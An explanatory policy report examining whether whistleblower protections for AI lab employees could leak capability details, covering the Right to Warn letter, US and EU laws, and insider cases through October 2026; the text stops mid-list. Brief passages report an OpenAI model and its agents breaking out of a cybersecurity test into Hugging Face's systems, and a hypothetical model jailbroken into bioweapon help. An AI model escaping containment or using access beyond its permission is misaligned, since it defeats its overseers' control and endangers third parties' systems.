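# Do Whistleblower Protections for AI Lab Employees Risk Leaking Dangerous Capability Details?

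## What AI employees want to disclose and what companies fear will leak

Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing people who report certain wrongs or dangers. American workers in aviation, nuclear power and mining have these protections. Since 2024, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example), have asked for something similar. Critics answer that a right to warn about a model could also lead to leaks of capability details, meaning non-public technical information about what the model can do and how its makers achieved that.

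Employees have something to warn about because they see the tests that went badly and know how long the safety team had to run them, while outsiders see only the finished model and whatever its maker publishes. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* (2024) reprints an explanation by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee. Hilton thought the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities was well drafted. But he said that if managers gave the team too little time to apply it, the public would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could report it only to the company.

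Governments are not much better placed. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, attribute this to the pace of progress, the opacity of the models and a shortage of technical staff in government agencies. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, add that in other industries whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Both groups campaign for AI whistleblower laws, and the fraud figure supports their case less than it seems to, because fraud is a familiar kind of crime and the AI dangers at issue are often unfamiliar and not criminal.

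Most whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, so it fits badly when the danger an AI employee wants to report may be legal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), imagines a company whose internal tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who told the government would fall outside California's general whistleblower statute unless the release broke some law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use a real case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law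 would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told a government body.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower attorney, thinks the gap is narrower. Cited in Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he argued that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that should cover a valid fear of catastrophe. Wilson and colleagues count 44 such states, but they report that courts have expected the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, which brings back the original problem. A given court may agree with Kohn, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't count on that.

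Contracts also limit what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them from revealing company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. OpenAI used to press departing staff to sign one or lose equity they had already earned. Beth Barnes, who signed one on leaving OpenAI, thought confidentiality was the bigger constraint, in a comment that Mowshowitz also reprinted. Confidentiality covers anything an employee saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. A company can therefore drop non-disparagement agreements without exposing any secrets, and the argument about leaks concerns only confidentiality agreements.

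### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

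The signatories addressed companies, not legislators. They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and will not punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
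3. It will support open criticism and let employees take risk-related concerns to any of those recipients or to the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
4. It will not retaliate against employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed".

The promise about public release is the controversial one, and it comes with conditions. The information has to relate to risk, and the employee should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Employees remain free to report their concerns to the public until there is an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once that process exists, they should use it first.

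The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In the public-release principle, they did not repeat the proviso about trade secrets, presumably on purpose, because a promise covering only non-secret information would add little to the principle on open criticism. They also made no exception for information that is dangerous in itself, so an employee who honestly judged a hazardous detail necessary to the warning could claim the promise covered it.

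Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticized this weakness in a public reply to the signatories, which Mowshowitz quotes. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he called it "obviously crazy" to give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", guided only by their own sense of what was right. Releasing a lab's confidential information, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous", he wrote, and he thought a narrower right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later go public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her answer covers objections raised during meetings,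 but Achiam was also worried about staff going public afterward.

As Mowshowitz said, "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for. He still thought the public-release principle went too far and would do more harm than good, but he found it reasonable to ask companies not to sue people for sounding the alarm. He also understood the principle's purpose. Saunders and Ziegler had explained that they wanted a reporting procedure people would use, and a company has little reason to build one if it faces no consequences for failing to.

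OpenAI's own response was milder and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. According to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company also stressed that discussion must not jeopardise the security of its technology, and it worried about disclosures to "bad actors" who could misuse it and harm America's lead in AI.

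### Three different fears

"Leak" can refer to three different fears, which call for different safeguards. One is that competitors will get a company's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that virtually any information can qualify, not just algorithms.

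LawAI supports whistleblower legislation but warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could take a rival's secrets "by simply poaching individual employees". An engineer who took a training method to a new employer could defend against a lawsuit by calling the disclosure a warning about risk. LawAI adds that developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

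AI companies' algorithmic secrets are worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods can be explained in a few spoken sentences. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but a rival AI company has all of those. Experts consulted for the study rated former employees as a feasible route even for the least capable attackers. That route exists without any whistleblower law, so a law should be judged by how much risk it would add.

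The fear about information hazards is more about harm to the public than harm to the company. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, such as working instructions for a pathogen. An employee who now keeps quiet for fear of a lawsuit might publish if the law removed that fear, might misjudge what is safe to publish, and could not take it back. LawAI warns that an overbroad law could protect public disclosures that "made it easier for bad actors or foreign powers to replicate those capabilities". Achiam ("outright dangerous") and OpenAI ("bad actors") raise similar concerns, but only in general terms and without an example of a disclosure that would do the damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is just as general, referring to "the misuse of information to compromise safety and security".

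Companies plan for this hazard in their own publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise to publish information on a model's capabilities and evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that techniques applied after a model's main training deserve such care. These techniques are often cheap and simple, so a small team could use them to make a publicly available model more capable.

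Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could also leak. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND wrote in an earlier report on securing weights that a thief would gain "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would pose risks like those of openly released models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. The report also notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

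A whistleblower law could weaken the security of model weights. Employees could gather files as evidence and pass them to lawyers or officials, which would leave more copies outside the company. Someone caught downloading weights could also claim to be collecting evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 44 routes of attack, and they group insiders with organised cybercriminals as a threat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for vetting staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Both works discuss insiders in general, so applying them to whistleblower law is an inference. LawAI does link whistleblower law to the security of weights, in an example about poaching, but only for a law that protects all disclosures.

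Whistleblower protections could also help prevent leaks. In a separate post, LawAI points out that a proposed federal bill would protect employees who report security holes through which foreign countries or other bad actors could steal model weights. As their main remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing up information so that fewer people know the whole picture, but this probably also leaves fewer people able to notice and report a danger.

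### Reports to the authorities, and to the press

Supporters mostly respond by giving up public disclosure. Wilson and colleagues would let AI whistleblowers share trade secrets with oversight bodies but keep the ban on sharing them publicly. LawAI suggests that a law could address companies' fears for their secrets by protecting only reports to a designated government office or hotline that handles them securely. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger to the public is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. They do not recommend such protection for the United States, where it would be unprecedented. These proposals are all narrower than what the 2024 signatories wanted from companies.

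Limiting protection to disclosures made to authorities removes most of the companies' poaching defence, because a new employer is not an authority. It does less to address the risk from extra copies of sensitive information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), on how companies might share test results with government, reports that companies fear leaks through poor security outside the company, a concern that also applies to government offices.

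Wilson and colleagues also argue that the fear may be overblown, because few whistleblowers in any industry have harmed a company by revealing trade secrets. Where it did happen, they write, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests did not work. This is fair evidence about commercial secrets but much weaker evidence about model weights or hazardous instructions, because one bad leak of either could matter more than a long clean record.

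An employee who has no protected way to report may also go to the press instead of keeping quiet. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues cite to show that AI employees want clearer protection, one respondent thought "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach" for urgent and significant concerns, but preferred more structured channels if they existed. A journalist has no duty to keep a company's secrets. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that, in a sample of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, half made their first report outside the organisation and more than 80% made their last report outside it. This fits the idea that blocked insiders look elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they go to the press, since "outside" includes regulators and famous cases are more likely to have ended in public.

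### What a warning has to contain

How much this matters depends on what the whistleblower's report contains. The information in LawAI's bioweapon case can be sorted into four levels, from least to most sensitive.

| What the report contains | In the bioweapon case | Does a warning need it? |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | The model helps people make bioweapons, and the company plans to release it | Always |
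| The test results | Scores, test conditions, and when managers saw them | Usually, as evidence |
| The method or the hazardous output itself | The prompts that beat the safeguards, or the instructions the model wrote | Rarely, and only for an authority that has to check the finding |
| Weights or access credentials | A copy of the model, or a password to the servers that hold it | No |

Employees can safely say that a model is dangerous without giving details, but such a claim is easy to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that the 2024 signatories' charges felt thin and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Test results give a regulator something to check. A company may well treat them as trade secrets, but a score showing that a model can help make a pathogen does not reveal how to make one. Wilson and colleagues also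 doubt that a finding of substantial risk is necessarily a trade secret.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. Some methods can be explained in a sentence or two, so a careless description of a test can reveal the method. Sometimes even the fact that a method exists is informative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. A precise warning about an unfixed security flaw also shows others how to exploit it, so that detail should go only to someone who can get the flaw fixed.

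An authority can verify the bioweapon finding without getting the dangerous material from the employee. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive reports about AI to have technical experts at hand, and experts who know which test to ask about could have the company rerun it in front of them. Officials who need to examine the model can likewise ask the company for access. An employee who sends them a copy of the weights creates a security risk and doesn't make the warning any more informative.

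## What whistleblower laws let AI employees disclose, and to whom

If an American employee gives a regulator secret test results, the company may fire them or sue them for revealing a trade secret. Most whistleblower laws deal only with the firing. The main protection against the lawsuit is an immunity that Congress added to federal trade secret law in 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

### The trade secret immunity

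Under the conditions LawAI quotes, the employee must disclose the secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The employee can also put the secret in a court filing made under seal, according to the text published by GovInfo. A journalist is never a permitted recipient. If the purpose and recipient are right, the secret qualifies however sensitive it is, whether it is a training method or a test score.

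The immunity is narrow. It removes liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", in the wording reproduced in Justia's *Exceptions to prohibitions*. It does not stop a company from firing the employee, and it may not stop a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* adds that the immunity does not excuse accessing material by unauthorized means.

At least one court has also made the immunity hard to use early in a case. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents home and given them to his lawyer. The employee cited the immunity and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the suit. The judge refused because the complaint alone did not show what was in the documents, whether the lawyer had all of them, or whether the employee planned to use them for anything else. An AI employee who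 takes one set of test results would probably find these questions easier to answer than one who copies a whole folder, but might still have to answer them in court.

The bigger problem is that the immunity depends on a "violation of law", so it does not apply if releasing a dangerous model is legal. This gap narrows when a legislature requires AI companies to follow their own safety plans, because ignoring a bad test result can then be illegal in itself.

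### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. Under an exception in the statute, employers may still act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. It would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks would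 have counted as employees. The bill gave employees no right to go public, but either official could have published a complaint, or a summary of it, if they decided this served the public interest.

The fight over SB 1047 was mostly about issues other than whistleblower protection. In its letter, for instance, OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models. LawAI recalls long arguments, ostensibly about the bill, that hardly discussed its contents. It finds that whistleblower protection has been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticized it for singling out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He did not mention whistleblowers or give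 leaks as a reason for the veto.

Newsom then turned to a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. They reasoned that a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, and put the public at clear risk, without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of such risks, as some cybersecurity rules do, and asked whether contractors and other third parties should be protected too.

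SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and has been in effect since January 2026, follows the first suggestion within tight limits. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared it with a bill in Congress, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work creates a catastrophic risk serious enough to be a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Gantt notes that a model contributing to users' psychotic episodes would probably not qualify.

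An employee can take such a report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent this. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, but it does not protect employees who go to the public or the press.

The most criticized limit is the definition of an employee, which covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The earlier draft that LawAI reviewed had covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. But other changes after that draft helped whistleblowers. The final law lowered the casualty threshold from more than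 100 people to more than 50, and it extended the ban on silencing employees, which had covered only company rules and policies, to contracts.

Staff outside the safety team also have some protection. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer who sees the company ignore its framework can therefore report a suspected violation of state law under the general statute. The federal immunity should cover any trade secrets in a confidential report to an official, but because of the general statute's trade secret exception, the company might still be able to fire the engineer for including them, so the engineer would be safest including as few as possible.

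### Proposals in Congress

The strongest federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, not just those at frontier developers.

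The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* text covers three kinds of report:

- A violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI.
- A failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to national security or to the public's health or safety.
- A security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".

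The "substantial and specific" standard has no casualty threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* stresses that employees would only have to act in good faith, not prove that a law was broken. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the 22 groups that endorsed the bill argued that past insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

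Employees could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. The list does not include the public or the press, but it is still long for reports about security lapses, which could help a thief if a recipient stored them carelessly.

S. 1792 protects an employee only for a "lawful act" of providing information, and it has no clause on trade secrets. Suppose an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, and the report contains a trade secret. The company could argue that the section 1833(b) immunity does not apply, that the disclosure was therefore unlawful, and that the bill does not protect it. The employee could reply that the bill defines a failure to respond to danger as an "AI violation". But the bill would forbid only retaliation against people who report that failure, not the failure itself, so a judge could rule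 either way. One sentence extending the immunity to these reports would settle the question.

The bill has not advanced since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, the latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegiPlex's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists a House companion, H.R. 3460. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu would lead the House bill.

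In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, and they were still urging changes to the amendment in August 2026. They say the amendment adds protections for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the same month, looks weaker. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, its whistleblower section protects employees and contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". The summary doesn't mention dangers that break no law. But the draft would require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so ignoring a warning might often be a violation anyway.

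It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as making the leading state whistleblower protections a national standard. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors would "federalize" California's frontier law, SB 53. If that displaced SB 53's whistleblower sections, California's safety staff could lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

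In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the framework as the FRONTIER Act. The announcement by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits and incident reports but no whistleblower protection. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

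### Public disclosure in the European Union

None of the American texts above protects disclosure to the public, which supports the claim that whistleblower protections don't extend beyond regulators. European law differs on this point. The EU adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act has applied the Directive to violations of the Act. Before then, an AI employee had to fit a report into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

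The Directive protects workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report inside the company or go straight to a national authority or an EU body, such as the Commission's AI Office, which runs an online reporting tool. The Directive also protects disclosure to the public in these situations:

- The employee reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
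- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could not be undone.
- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that going to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

An employee who meets the Directive's conditions may lawfully reveal trade secrets, even in a public disclosure. One of those conditions limits what the employee can disclose. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive also does not excuse an employee who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

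The Directive also has a gap, because it covers only breaches of EU law, not dangers in general. This matters less for frontier models than a similar gap would in most of the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure the models against theft. However, member states' national laws provide the protection, so an employee in San Francisco probably could not use it to fight a dismissal there.

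| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive it | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b), in force | Anyone, but only from trade secret liability | A suspected violation of law | Officials, a lawyer, a court under seal | Immunity if disclosed in confidence |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical harm | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, or a breach of the bill | California's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | No new immunity |
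| SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No new immunity |
| S. 1792, pending | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | No clause |
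| Great American AI Act, draft | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal AI law | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, in force for the AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Lawful if necessary to reveal the breach |

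### One ignored test result under each law

Suppose a safety tester at a large California developer finds that a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen. She tells her managers, who ignore the result and schedule the release. She could pass on information at four levels: the fact that the danger exists, the test results, the method or hazardous output, and the weights or access credentials.

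Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that the mere fact that a developer has achieved a capability can be a trade secret, if the company keeps it secret and a competitor would gain from knowing it. So an employee needs legal protection even to say that a model is dangerous.

SB 53 protects her because she is responsible for assessing the risk and the law counts a biological weapon among catastrophic harms. She can report the danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority and include scores, test conditions and the dates when managers saw them. The company would probably argue that the model only repeated what anyone could find elsewhere, since SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. To rebut that, she would have to show some of the model's output.

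Her protection under trade secret law depends on the company's safety framework. If the company promised in its framework to delay release after such a result, ignoring the result is a suspected violation of SB 53, and the federal immunity covers the secrets she gives in confidence to officials or to her lawyer. If the framework left the decision to managers, they may have broken no law. SB 53 would still forbid retaliation, which might include a lawsuit against her, but the federal immunity might not apply.

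SB 53 and the immunity treat the prompts that got past the safeguards, and the instructions the model wrote, the same as the scores. The immunity covers them too if she can show that she sent them solely to report a violation. It does not expressly exclude model weights, but she would struggle to explain why she needed to include a copy of the model in a report. The immunity also would not cover getting that copy, or a password, by unauthorized means.

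S. 1792 would also let her send the same information to Congress. The bill would matter more to a contractor who ran the same test, because SB 53 does not protect contractors. Under the draft Great American AI Act, either of them would first have to identify a violation of federal AI law, which again might depend on the wording of the company's framework.

If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to a French authority or to the AI Office, and could include secrets that she reasonably thought necessary to show the breach. If the release were days away, she might also have grounds to go public immediately. She could then publish the warning and probably a summary of the scores. It would be very hard for her to show that she needed to publish the pathogen instructions, and even harder to show that she needed to publish the weights.

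In California, neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity would protect her if she gave any of this to a journalist, even if the Attorney General had done nothing for a year.

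## What AI insiders have disclosed since 2024, and how companies responded

Most AI insiders who have spoken out since 2024 went to the press or the public, where American law protects them least. Their cases are a useful test of whether whistleblowers leak dangerous details, because the insiders decided what to hold back without any official screening their disclosures.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

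In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, had left the month before without agreeing to the terms. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

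OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, which meant Kokotajlo could keep his stake. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

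These documents were confidential, but they contained no capability details at all. A competitor could learn nothing from them about building a model.

In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. They cited the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had made them waive the rewards that the SEC pays for tips.

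OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. This response did not settle whether the older confidentiality agreements had required the company's consent. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

The whistleblowers had complained to an authority, but their letter about the complaint soon reached a newspaper. The letter was about contracts, so no damage followed, but a letter full of test results could have reached a newspaper the same way.

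Former staff later criticized how OpenAI handled risk. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Former employees also wrote that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures when it deployed GPT-4 in India. These accusations concerned how managers ran the company and did not explain how any model worked.

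### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. In June he said, in an account Mowshowitz relays, that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security badly inadequate to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a security incident, and that the company then gave him a formal warning.

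The stated reason for the firing was a different document, in which Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that staff often did this at the time, and that he had checked the document for sensitive material and redacted a reference to a future computing cluster. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

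OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The company has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check whether his redactions were good enough. If his account is right, the recipients learned something about the company's plans but nothing about its methods. A planning date can be a trade secret, but it would not help anyone build a model.

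The memo was probably the more sensitive of the two documents because it described weaknesses that a thief could use. He gave it only to people who could fix the weaknesses. S. 1792, the Senate's whistleblower bill, would protect an employee who reported a security lapse to managers in this way, but not one who sent a planning document to outside researchers.

### Testimony to the Senate

On September 17, 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from four former insiders. One of them, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, said that for long periods, flaws in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

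Saunders spoke about the past and did not describe the flaws. Critics might fear a public statement about the security of model weights, but this one would have told a thief only that OpenAI had been careless, not how to get in. Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, a test result the company had published itself a few days earlier.

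Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted stronger whistleblower protection because so few rules govern AI work that employees cannot be sure existing law covers them. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth, and neither he nor Toner needed technical secrets to make their arguments.

The fourth witness, Margaret Mitchell, had helped lead Google's AI ethics team. Google fired her in 2021, saying that she had moved confidential business documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Her case is an early example of an AI company dismissing an internal critic over her handling of information. No reported harm followed from the four witnesses' Senate testimony.

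### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon knew far more about current methods than most of these witnesses. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic as a pretraining researcher, working on the first and largest stage of a model's training. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

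In his warning, Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he explained his concern about competition: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He could describe these beliefs and motives without revealing a training method, and Anthropic does not appear to have accused him of leaking one.

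The company's response was unusually friendly. Paddo recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he shared more of Coxon's views than he rejected, though he also set out a plan for continuing to develop AI. Some of Coxon's former colleagues repeated his warning while still working there. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" However, Coxon gave up his equity when he left after only four months.

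Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. A warning without technical evidence can evidently get attention, though some people find it less persuasive. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them.

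The New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on October 5. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes one of the bills before the council, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after a reported violation. Such rewards could encourage insiders to come forward, but could also encourage them to strengthen their case by copying more files than they need. A reward scheme would therefore need clear rules about what evidence to send.

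### The October 2026 firings at OpenAI

The dispute closest to the critics' fear began on October 1, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The researchers allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to the newspaper's account as relayed by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

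OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In a later statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what the information was or whether its release did any harm.

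The researchers answered on October 8 in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the company's own safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with anyone "outside the mandates of our jobs", and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Each of them also gave a separate account:

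- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak had been a point of contact for the investigators, and he said that talking to METR was his job.
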